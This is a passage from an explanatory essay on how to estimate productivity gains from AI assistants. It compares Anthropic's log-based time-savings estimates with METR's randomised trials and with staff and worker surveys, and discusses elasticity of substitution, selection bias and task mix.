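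After a large improvement, people may move many hours between tasks, which changes the weights. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production. Each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem predicts that the same fall in productivity would reduce output by the same amount in either case. But shoppers can go to another store, while most businesses can't operate without electricity. Baqaee and Farhi also estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, nearly three times the 0.23% that the simple weights imply.

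Large improvements also bring smaller gains than the theorem predicts when the parts of an economy depend on one another. When an industry improves quickly, its products become cheap and it takes a smaller share of spending, while slow industries take a larger share. This is known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that such effects took 20 percentage points off the growth of US total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014.

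For a small saving, it makes no difference whether you multiply a task's weight by the time saving, by the logarithm of the factor, or by the factor minus one. For a saving of 80%, it makes an enormous difference. Here are the results for tasks that take up 11% of working time:

| Calculation | 5% time saving | 80% time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Share × time saving | 0.55% | 8.8% |
| Share × ln(factor) | 0.56% | 17.7% |
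| Share × (factor − 1) | 0.58% | 44% |

All of these versions of the theorem are valid for small changes. Choosing one for a large change means making an assumption about how people would respond to that change.

### A formula for large speedups

The missing information is the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how readily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If it is zero, extra work of one kind is useless without more of the other. Cunningham gives a formula for the total gain when AI speeds up a share *s* of a person's time, measured before AI, by a factor *b*, and the elasticity between this work and the rest is *e*:

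output with AI ÷ output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × b^(e−1))^(1/(e−1))

The formula assumes that people divide their time sensibly, so as to produce as much value as they can.

With Anthropic's numbers, s = 0.11 and b = 5. When e = 0, the part inside the outer brackets is 0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5 = 0.912, and raising it to the power of −1 gives 1.096, a gain of about 10%. When e = 2, the result is 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44, a gain of 44%. The formula is undefined at e = 1 because the exponent divides by zero, but as e approaches 1, the result approaches b^s, which is 5^0.11 = 1.19, a gain of 19%.

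| Elasticity | Total gain | Gain per year over ten years | Weekly hours on the AI-assisted tasks (4.4 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 19% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 2.6% | 8.7 |
| 2 | 44% | 3.7% | 15.3 |

The last column applies the same model to someone who works 40 hours a week, which makes the elasticities easier to judge. At an elasticity of 2, the person spends more than a third of the week on tasks that used to take up 11% of it, because AI has made time spent on them so much more productive. If these tasks were perfect substitutes for the rest of the person's work, the person would do only these tasks and become five times as productive.

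At an elasticity of 1, the share of time spent on a task doesn't change. A teacher who spent 4.4 hours a week on lesson plans still does, but produces five times as many. Anthropic's figure of 1.8% a year therefore depends on people producing much more of whatever AI makes faster, and on the extra output being worth something. Without that extra output, only about 9% of working time would be free for other things.

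Anthropic's method is exact for savings of any size if the elasticity is 1. Baqaee and Farhi describe this as a very special case, because the weights then stay constant however much productivity changes. The formula gives strange results for very large speedups, such as a total gain of 66% if AI made the same 11% of work 100 times faster.

When the speedup factor is small, the elasticity hardly matters. In one of Cunningham's examples, AI makes half of a person's work 1.1 times as fast, and the gain is between 4.8% and 5.0% for any elasticity from 0 to 2. The uncertainty in Anthropic's total comes from applying a very large speedup factor to a small part of each job.

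### When the slow tasks set the pace

At an elasticity of zero, a person has to do all the parts of a job in fixed proportions. AI cuts 4.4 hours of work to 53 minutes, so a 40-hour week's work takes about 36.5 hours. The person can use the remaining 3.5 hours to do more, but has to spend most of that time on tasks AI doesn't speed up, because extra AI-assisted work would be useless without them. This gives the 10% gain. Even if AI did its part instantly, the gain would be only 12%, because the other 89% of the work would take as long as before. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

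Some jobs are clearly a bit like this. Anthropic's example is a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to travel to every property, so a faster report doesn't help much if the next inspection isn't finished. The chats also contained many requests for help with lesson plans and debugging, but none that matched supervising other programmers, running a school club or enforcing classroom rules. The tasks missing from the chats take up a growing share of the job as AI speeds up the rest.

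As a result, further improvements in AI have less and less effect. Suppose the factor on the 11% rises from 5 to 25. At an elasticity of 1, this raises output by another 19%, as much as the first fivefold improvement did. At an elasticity of zero, it adds only 2%, because the AI-assisted tasks already take up less than 3% of the person's time. An AI developer could therefore report a large increase in time savings factors from its logs while the workers got hardly any more done.

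The bottleneck also matters more when the savings are concentrated in fewer tasks. If AI made 7.7% of work 10 times faster, the gain at an elasticity of 1 would be 19%, the same as if it made 11% of work 5 times faster. At an elasticity of zero, the gain would be 7% in the first case and 10% in the second. Two sets of logs can therefore produce the same headline figure even if slow tasks would limit the gain more in one than in the other.

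The January edition of the Index tests this for both of its samples. Anthropic applied an elasticity to the tasks within each occupation, then added up the occupations as before:

| Elasticity within occupations | Gain in labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 |

Usage of the developer interface was concentrated in fewer tasks, so its results were more sensitive to the elasticity. Discounting the savings for failed work made less difference when the elasticity was low. At an elasticity of 0.5, the discount reduced the estimates only to 0.8 points for chats and 0.6 for the developer interface.

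These elasticities aren't directly comparable to Cunningham's. As Anthropic describes its formula, it raises each task's speedup to the power of (e − 1)/e and weights the result by the task's old share of time, while Cunningham's formula uses the power e − 1. Anthropic's formula is right for workers who get the speedup but keep dividing their hours as before. Cunningham's workers also move hours between tasks, which always helps them. For a fivefold speedup on 11% of work, an elasticity of 0.5 in Anthropic's formula therefore gives the same 10% gain as an elasticity of zero in Cunningham's. If workers could adjust their time, an elasticity of 0.5 would give 13%, or about 1.3% a year.

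The difference is a little odd, because Anthropic attributes its higher estimates to the fact that workers can move towards the tasks AI speeds up most. With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula it describes gives 25% for the simplified case, while letting workers adjust their time would give 29%.

### Which elasticity to use

Economists disagree on the right number. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute and shares an author, Peter McCrory, with the 2025 study. Anthropic's more recent economic modelling therefore treats tasks as complements, meaning that slow tasks limit the gains, but the 1.8% figure was calculated without that assumption.

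An elasticity between groups of occupations may be a poor guide to the tasks within one job. Baqaee and Farhi report that different industries tend to be complements, but firms in the same industry tend to be substitutes. An economy needs both steel and electricity, but it doesn't much matter which steelworks supplies the steel. Tasks can also be complements or substitutes. An inspector can't replace a site visit with a better report, but a programmer can sometimes replace a long design document with a quick prototype. How easily one task can replace another probably differs between jobs, and even between pairs of tasks in the same job.

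Cunningham guesses that language models are mostly substitutes for other uses of a person's time, because he largely uses them for things he wouldn't otherwise do, such as fact checking, literature reviews and visualisations. Substitutes have a higher elasticity, which in the formula means a larger gain for a given time share. But if people spent almost no time on these things before AI, the gain may still be small because that share is tiny.

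He also warns against using one constant elasticity for large savings. A teacher might want twice as many practice exercises for a class but have no use for twenty times as many. The elasticity could be high for the first few extra hours' worth of output and close to zero after that. Ideally, researchers would measure how much time people choose to spend on a task at several different speeds and calculate the gain from the whole curve.

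The slow tasks may also get faster. Anthropic notes that the largest gains from electricity and computing came from reorganising production around them, and its method can't predict that kind of change. If code review is holding up a software company's engineers, the company can change how it does reviews or use AI for those too. This is a good reason to doubt that the lowest estimates will hold for ten years, but it isn't evidence for any particular elasticity for the way people work now.

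If the 11% share and the factor of 5 are right, a total gain of 10% to 20% seems more plausible than 44%. A 44% gain would require people to more than triple the time they spend on the tasks AI helps with, and to keep finding the extra output valuable. But the factor of 5 may be too high. If it were 2.5, the gain would fall from 19% to 11% at an elasticity of 1, and from 10% to 7% at an elasticity of zero.

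## Which tasks appear in the logs

Anthropic's factor of 5 describes the requests people chose to bring to Claude, partly because they expected Claude to do them well. The factor could therefore be right for the logs but wrong for the rest of people's work.

People's choices shape the logs in three ways. They use AI for some kinds of work and not others, so a programmer's logs might be full of tests and bug fixes but contain no meetings. Within one kind of work, they hand over the pieces AI does fastest. A secretary might ask Claude for a memo based on finished notes, but write one alone if it requires phoning three colleagues. They also take on work they wouldn't have done without AI, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they used to check in a spreadsheet.

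Each of these makes the average time savings factor too high as a measure of how much more people achieve, but some are easier to correct than others. Researchers can correct for the missing meetings by applying the factor only to hours worked with AI and counting all other hours as unchanged. Anthropic does roughly this when it assigns no gain to O\*NET tasks missing from its sample. It has no similar correction within an O\*NET entry, because chat logs don't include the memos the secretary wrote alone. The dashboard makes the factor too high even for hours worked with AI, because the log-based saving includes hours that nobody would have spent on it without AI.

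Trials can have the opposite bias, since the tasks that developers held back from METR's second trial probably included some with the largest savings.

People use AI for reasons other than speed. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, they said that they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimated how much time AI would save on simple tasks. In its experiment, participants took about 70 seconds to do easy tasks with AI and 60 seconds without it. So logs contain some tasks that AI slowed down. These tasks probably don't cancel out the selection for tasks where AI saves time, since losing ten seconds on a one-minute task matters little next to saving hours on a long one.

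It is harder to tell how selectively people use AI within a kind of work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked Korean workers in mid-2025 how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks. Workers reported spending 9.8% less time developing educational materials, one of the largest reductions in the survey. Anthropic estimated a 96% reduction for requests to develop a curriculum. You would expect a gap like this if AI did a tenth of the work almost instantly and left the rest unchanged. But much of the gap could have other causes, such as light use of AI or teachers spending the time they saved on producing more materials.

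### Today's hours or the hours before AI

Anthropic weights its estimates of time saved on each task by how long people spend on that task in a typical job, which mostly means a job without AI. METR's transcripts instead show how people spend their time when working with AI.

This is why METR's researcher, with four hours of coding at a factor of 4 and four hours of meetings, has an overall factor of 2.5 if those are today's hours and 1.6 if they are the hours before AI. If the researcher split the day evenly both before and after getting the coding agent, both factors are correct. The researcher then produces four times as much code and attends the same number of meetings, but neither factor measures how much more valuable the day is. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, the day is worth twice as much as before, which is between the two factors.

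Cunningham calculated how the gain depends on when the time share is measured. Here AI makes 10% of a person's work five times as fast:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the 10% is from before AI | Gain if the 10% is from today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

A log alone can't distinguish between two people who now spend 10% of the day on a task that AI speeds up but spent different amounts of time on it before. At an elasticity of 2, people move a lot of time to whatever AI speeds up, so the person must have spent only about 2% of the day on the task before, and there was little existing work to speed up. At an elasticity of zero, the person used to spend 36% of the day on it, so the gain is much larger.

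Cunningham gives an example from his own work. Suppose he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. He would appear to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if he also spent five minutes a day on literature reviews before AI, the formula for an elasticity of 1 gives a gain of only about 5%.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR's note on task mix, published in May 2026, gives names to these different measures. *Old tasks* are the ones a person would do in a typical day without AI available, and *new tasks* are the ones the person chooses once it is available. (New tasks include anything the person still does by hand.) This gives three kinds of uplift:

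- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times longer the old tasks take without AI than with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- **Value uplift** is the factor by which AI raises the worth of what the person produces in a given time, allowing for the change in tasks.

METR's main result is that, under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks.

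In its example, a software engineer works an eight-hour day and completes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. METR assumes that a day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, so the value uplift is 41%.

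With a larger speedup, the three measures are much further apart. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old day | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| New day | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Hours for the old day's work, without and with AI | 8 and 6 | 8 and 4.8 |
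| Hours for the new day's work, without and with AI | 12 and 8 | 24 and 8 |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value uplift | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

A log-based study of the second engineer would report that AI had tripled productivity, but the engineer's work is worth only a little over twice as much as before. The estimate would be too high even if the judge made no errors and the log covered the whole day.

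### Why value lies in between

The first example shows the reasoning behind METR's result. With AI, the engineer could do the old day's work in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything, which would raise the value of the day by 33%. If the engineer chooses a different mix of tasks, that mix must be at least as good, so the value uplift can't be less than 33%.

We can find the upper limit by working out how much of the new mix the engineer could have done without AI. Four documents and eight pull requests would have taken 12 hours, so an eight-hour day would have fit two thirds of that, or about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests. The engineer could have chosen this before AI but chose four of each, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 50% more than the old one.

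METR took the argument from the economics of price indices, where it dates back to work by Konüs in 1924. When some goods get cheaper, people buy more of them. Their gain is more than the fall in the cost of their old shopping basket, because they can do better by switching, but less than the fall in the cost of their new basket, because they wouldn't have bought that basket at the old prices.

Both steps assume that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, which won't hold if the team has no use for more documents. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about how people value their work, and METR replied that its main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives a second version of the argument, which measures gains in hours instead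 of percentages. This version doesn't need value to grow in proportion to output, but it assumes that every hour of spare time is worth the same.

### When people don't allocate their time well

Both versions also require people to know how much AI helps with each task and to divide their time so as to get the most value. METR lists several reasons why this may not be true:

- People act on how much they think AI speeds them up, which can differ from how much it does.
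- They may use AI on a task to learn how, or to find out what it can do, even if that makes them slower today.
- There is no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks.
- It is very hard to give people incentives to be as productive as possible.

Kwa adds that people may write more code with AI because it is fun or convenient, or because their organisation encourages it.

Problems like these can reverse the order. If AI made documents more pleasant to write but no faster, the first engineer might spend six hours writing six documents and two hours on four pull requests. The same work would take 10 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks would be 25%, less than the 33% on old tasks. The value uplift would be 22%. Researchers who relied on METR's result would wrongly conclude that the true gain was at least 33%.

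An employee may also allocate time well by their own standards but not by their employer's. Suh and Oh asked workers how AI had changed their output and their time, and found almost no correlation between the two changes (0.008). They conclude that workers mostly took the time they saved as leisure on the job. In Cunningham and Whitfill's second version, this leisure can count as value because time not spent on tasks is worth something to the worker, but it wouldn't show up in a company's output.

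### Work done only because it became cheap

The gap between uplift on new tasks and value uplift is largest when AI makes a very slow task quick. METR uses the term *Cadillac task* for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham explains the name by saying that AI is more like a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota than a discount on every car. Someone who would otherwise have bought a Toyota gets a better car, but the gain is worth less to them than the full price of a Cadillac.

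In an invented example, an analyst can build a dashboard in half an hour with AI, and it would take 10 hours without. The analyst used to build none and now builds four a month. One is worth two hours of the analyst's time, two are worth an hour each, and the fourth is only just worth the half hour it takes. Together they are worth 4.5 hours and take two to build, a gain of 2.5 hours. A log-based estimate gives a saving of 38 hours, since 40 hours of unaided work took two. The saving on tasks the analyst did before having AI is zero, because those tasks didn't include dashboards.

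The 2.5 hours is the area under the demand curve, which shows how many dashboards the analyst would build depending on how long each one takes. The log-based calculation counts every dashboard as worth 10 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for tasks like this, the estimate can be too high by any factor, because the time the work would take without AI can increase without limit while its usefulness stays the same.

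One Claude Code user started building personal apps once a new model could produce a working one from a single request. The apps would have taken months to write by hand, but he hadn't thought them worth even the smaller effort they required with earlier AI tools. They were therefore worth less to him than that smaller effort, and counting the months as time saved would greatly overstate his gain.

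Two small pieces of evidence suggest that people often use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. In Anthropic's staff survey, respondents estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Their examples included dashboards, documentation, testing and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. In METR's transcript study, one staff member judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of eight of their own pull requests without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that person's work would have taken without AI. Neither figure is precise, since the survey figure is a guess about a hypothetical and the METR figure comes from one person.

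If someone spends an hour with AI on work that would take five hours without it, and they wouldn't otherwise have done 47% of that work, the extra work accounts for 2.35 of the five hours. Counting it as worthless reduces the speedup from a factor of 5 to 2.65.

But if the person is spending their time sensibly, the extra work should be worth at least as much as what they could have done by hand in the same minutes. If it took 47% of the hour, this raises the factor from 2.65 to about 3.1, so the true figure is between 3.1 and 5, assuming the durations are right. Kwa uses the same reasoning to set a minimum value for what he calls barely useful code. Most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25 times on such code, so it should be worth at least 4% as much as important code that would take as long to write by hand.

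Some of the extra work may be worth far more than the minimum. Anthropic classified 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks as fixes for minor annoyances, such as badly structured code, that people say they would usually put off. Each fix may save colleagues a few minutes every week for years. METR also points out that measuring speed can miss higher-value tasks that AI makes possible. A researcher who can now run ten exploratory experiments might find a result that changes the project. People choose tasks based on what they expect them to be worth, and the actual value may be higher or lower.

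In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value. METR had expected an even larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. The speedup for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website has little value.

### Whether Anthropic's total is too low or too high

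Anthropic's economy-wide total uses the O\*NET list of tasks, which describes jobs as they were before AI. METR says one might therefore expect the total to be a lower bound on value uplift, because it leaves out the benefit of spending more time on tasks that AI speeds up.

This is only partly right, because Anthropic doesn't calculate the uplift on old tasks. With a fivefold speedup on 11% of working time, that uplift would be about 10%. The published total is equivalent to 19% because it also assumes an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is lower, the true gain is between 10% and 19%, and Anthropic's total is too high even if all its inputs are correct.

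METR thinks the total is too high for a different reason, which is that each O\*NET entry covers a wide range of work. In METR's examples, Claude may well make people five times as fast at translating a paragraph into French or writing a memo from supplied source material, but the corresponding entries also cover translating difficult legal documents and preparing financial statements.

Suppose a secretary spends 10 hours a week preparing documents, including one hour on memos. Claude speeds up the memos by a factor of 5 but can't help with the other documents. With Claude, the work takes 9.2 hours, an overall speedup of about 1.09 times. But only the memos appear in the logs, so Anthropic's method applies a factor of 5 to all 10 hours. Document preparation's contribution to the total is proportional to the logarithm of the speedup, and the logarithm of 5 is about 19 times the logarithm of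 1.09, so the contribution is about 19 times too large.

Checking how long the secretary spends on the entry wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. The secretary might use Claude to write many more memos, cut back on other documents and still spend 10 hours a week on the entry. The unchanged hours would look like an elasticity of 1, as Anthropic's method assumes, although the extra memos might be worth very little. METR concludes that if people can shift enough work within an entry, an arbitrarily large speedup in the logs is compatible with an arbitrarily small value uplift.

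Windfall Trust doubts the examples, arguing that chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish, and that O\*NET tasks are already detailed enough that there may be little reason to divide them further. This is a fair point about some entries. If nearly all of a translator's work is ordinary business letters, a sample of requests to translate such letters should represent it well. But Claude may be able to finish one memo without being able to finish all the other kinds of document in the secretary's entry. Anthropic acknowledges that its calculation assumes the estimates are reliable averages for every instance of a task, and that people probably bring Claude the instances where they think it will be most useful.

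The total falls quickly if the factor of 5 applies to only part of each entry. At an elasticity of 1, it would be about 9% if the factor applied to half of the hours, and 4.5% if it applied to a quarter. Anthropic counts no gain for tasks that rarely appear in the chats, which biases the total downward. METR's conclusion that the total is too high still seems more likely to be right, because the missing tasks would have to add a lot to offset even moderate selection within entries.

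### What data would help

Researchers could estimate the value uplift from AI by recording how people spend their time before and after they get it. They could calculate the elasticity from the speedup and the change in time shares, then use it to calculate the uplift. With Anthropic's numbers, for example, a fall from 4.4 to 2.1 weekly hours on AI-assisted tasks would imply an elasticity of about 0.5 and a total gain of 13%.

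The time records would need to be more detailed than O\*NET entries to separate the memos from the secretary's other documents. People who haven't started using AI are also getting harder to find. Suh and Oh avoided this problem by asking current users how their hours and output compared with the time before AI, but people may not remember accurately.

Researchers could also ask people which of the tasks in their logs they would have done anyway. METR's transcript study did this for only eight pull requests, and asking about a few hundred tasks would take little of anyone's time. Researchers could then ask how long each task would have to take before the person decided to skip it. In the dashboard example, the answers would be two hours, one hour, one hour and half an hour, which is enough to calculate the gain of 2.5 hours.

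These answers would still be guesses about hypothetical choices. Cunningham suggests testing people's actual choices by making AI slower to use, for instance with a delay or five minutes of CAPTCHAs before each task. If someone stops making dashboards when each one takes five minutes longer, the dashboards weren't worth much more than the half hour they took. But small delays can't show how much people value the tasks they keep doing, and few people would put up with a delay of several hours.

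## How log estimates compare with experiments and surveys

Randomised trials have found much smaller gains from AI than log-based estimates have, and surveys of workers mostly fall in between. In METR's two trials, open-source developers with access to AI worked on average at 0.84 to 1.22 times their speed without it. METR's transcript study estimated a factor of 1.5 to 13 for its own staff. AI improved between the studies, which explains some of the gap. The methods also cover different tasks, and survey respondents interpret "productivity" differently.

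### METR's two trials

From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. For those tasks, they mostly used Cursor Pro (a code editor with built-in AI) with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

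Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is poor evidence about today's coding agents. The developers' mistake is still relevant because surveys depend on people judging their own speedup. If "20% faster" means 20% less time, the developers estimated a speedup factor of 1.25 when it was actually 0.84, so their estimate was about 50% too high. METR knows of no other study comparing survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

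METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed each task before METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it, then recorded how long the task took. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. In February 2026, METR reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

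METR doesn't trust these results, mainly because so many developers refused to take part or held back tasks. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably contributed, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

Some developers who did submit tasks were less likely to finish those for which METR disallowed AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI will look too short and the gain from AI too small. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran may also have overstated how long their tasks took with AI. Some developers said that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between tasks done with and without AI.

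*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data to see how much the missing tasks might affect the result. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample. It was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour less with AI, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. Under these assumptions, the speedup was about 20%.

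That adjustment is deliberately chosen to give a high estimate, but it can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample. Finishing the issue in two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time. If the missing half of the work were all like that, the overall saving would be about 48%, a speedup of 1.9 times. Some of the missing tasks were surely less extreme, so the actual saving is probably well below 48%, but the trial data aren't enough to tell how far below.

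### Why trials are biased down and logs up

The tasks that developers hold back from a trial fill their logs in ordinary work. If AI can't help with a task, developers lose nothing by submitting it to a trial, but in ordinary work they do it by hand and leave no transcript.

Here is an invented developer with ten tasks, each of which takes four hours without AI:

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each with AI | In the trial | In the logs |
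|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| AI helps a little | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| AI doesn't help | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |

Together, the ten tasks take 40 hours without AI and 28 with it, a speedup factor of 1.43. The trial covers seven of them, which take 28 hours without AI and 25 with it, a factor of 1.12 (a 12% gain). The logs cover six, which take 24 hours without AI and 12 with it, a factor of 2 (a 100% gain). The two estimates differ this much even though every duration is correct.

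The gap widens when people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise do. If the developer also spends half an hour making a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand, the factor from the logs rises to 2.7, even if the dashboard is hardly worth the half hour. The trial's result doesn't change, because nobody would submit a ten-hour dashboard to the trial knowing they might have to build it without AI.

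Selection also affects which people are measured. Enthusiastic AI users stay out of trials, and people who never use AI have no logs. METR therefore thinks its second trial probably gives a lower bound, and it calls the time-savings factor from its transcripts a soft upper bound. The two bounds don't form a range for any one group, because the transcripts come from METR's staff and the trial measured open-source developers, who do different work.

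Trials don't cleanly measure how much AI speeds up the tasks people did before they had it, either. By late 2025, some developers were choosing different kinds of tasks because they had AI agents. METR says the tasks in its trials plausibly fall somewhere between those people would choose without AI and those they would choose with it.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were 50% more productive on average. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. About one in seven said their productivity had more than doubled.

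These answers imply a fairly modest speedup on the work done with Claude. If people spent 60% of their current hours working with Claude and worked at their usual speed for the other 40%, a 50% gain means the assisted work went about 1.8 times as fast as usual. If the 60% refers to hours before AI, it went about 2.3 times as fast. Three months later, Anthropic estimated a fivefold speedup from its users' chats.

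Anthropic's staff had reasons to give high answers, since they work for the company that makes Claude and their responses weren't anonymous. Just over half responded to posts in the company's chat channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. Anthropic points out that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. That is consistent with a real gain, but agents can also make it easier to produce more but smaller pull requests.

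The 50% figure averages very different experiences. For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. But some spent more time when they used Claude, often because they had to debug its code or work out what it had written. Anthropic suggests that its staff became more productive with AI, unlike METR's first group, because they had learned which tasks to do themselves, such as those that require a lot of unwritten knowledge about a project. This is plausible, and choosing tasks this way is also one of the habits that make a speedup estimated from logs too high for a whole job.

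Anthropic surveyed 16 staff for its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% (a factor of about 2.5) and a median of 100%, according to the company's system card, as quoted in the AI newsletter The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). One answer can change the mean substantially in a sample this small. If only one person gave the 700% figure, the mean for the other 15 was about 115%.

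Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic also counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

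The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic described in April 2026, came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic reports that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x compared with having no AI. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the factors, so a few very large answers affect it less.) The ordinary mean for Opus 4.6 was 2.5x, and a geometric mean can't be higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers. So by either kind of mean, the reported gain grew by at least 59% in about two months, though much of this could come from asking a different set of people.

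### What "4x" might mean

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a fourfold gain could mean several things. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and its essay distinguishes these questions:

- If staff did last week's work again without AI, how many times longer would it take?
- If the company lost AI but its staff could do everything faster, including meetings and thinking, how many times faster would they have to be for it to be just as productive?
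- If the company lost AI but could hire more people like its current staff, how many times larger would it have to be?

The first is close to what METR calls uplift on new tasks, and a log-based estimate measures the same thing for the work that appears in the logs. The second is *researcher uplift*, which the essay calls serial labor acceleration. Its answer should be lower than the first's if people use AI for a lot of low-value work. For a given benefit from AI, the third's answer should be the highest, because doubling the number of people helps less than doubling everyone's speed.

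The essay's guess is that researcher uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55x, and that well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This is a low-confidence guess based on conversations and experience with the model, not a measurement. But it shows that 4x and 1.55x could both be honest descriptions of the same workplace. Anthropic has since published more about the poll in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

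A comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay suggests another reason for high answers. People who have just received a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their days and now go quickly, but they haven't yet noticed which other tasks have become the bottleneck. If so, Anthropic might get lower answers by asking again after two months, even if the model were just as useful.

Another comment quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a podcast in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. The survey with a mean gain of 152% was from the same month. Amodei was probably talking about the company's overall progress, which depends on more than how fast its staff work, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

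### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to avoid some of this confusion in its February to April 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, who included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on which of three questions METR used to measure value. METR's questions included how many months it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to replace them.

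Two of the value questions should have had nearly equivalent answers, but the responses clearly differed. People evidently find it hard to put a number on value, however carefully the question is worded. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR checked the seven people who had reported value gains of 10x or more in at least two answers. It could review public work from two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, or they may have overcorrected.

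Respondents also put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3x. In the first trial, which was under way at the time, AI slowed developers down, though they were different people and mostly used one tool. Respondents may remember past gains as larger than they were, or AI may have helped the trial's developers unusually little because they knew their projects so well.

### The figures side by side

The table converts each result to a factor, so 1 means no change. The trials' confidence intervals are in brackets.

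| Source | People | Date | What it measured | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 16 open-source developers | February–June 2025 | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Same trial, developers' belief | The same 16 | 2025 | Self-reported speed | about 1.25 |
| Anthropic, staff survey | 132 engineers and researchers | August 2025 | Self-reported productivity | 1.5 (mean) |
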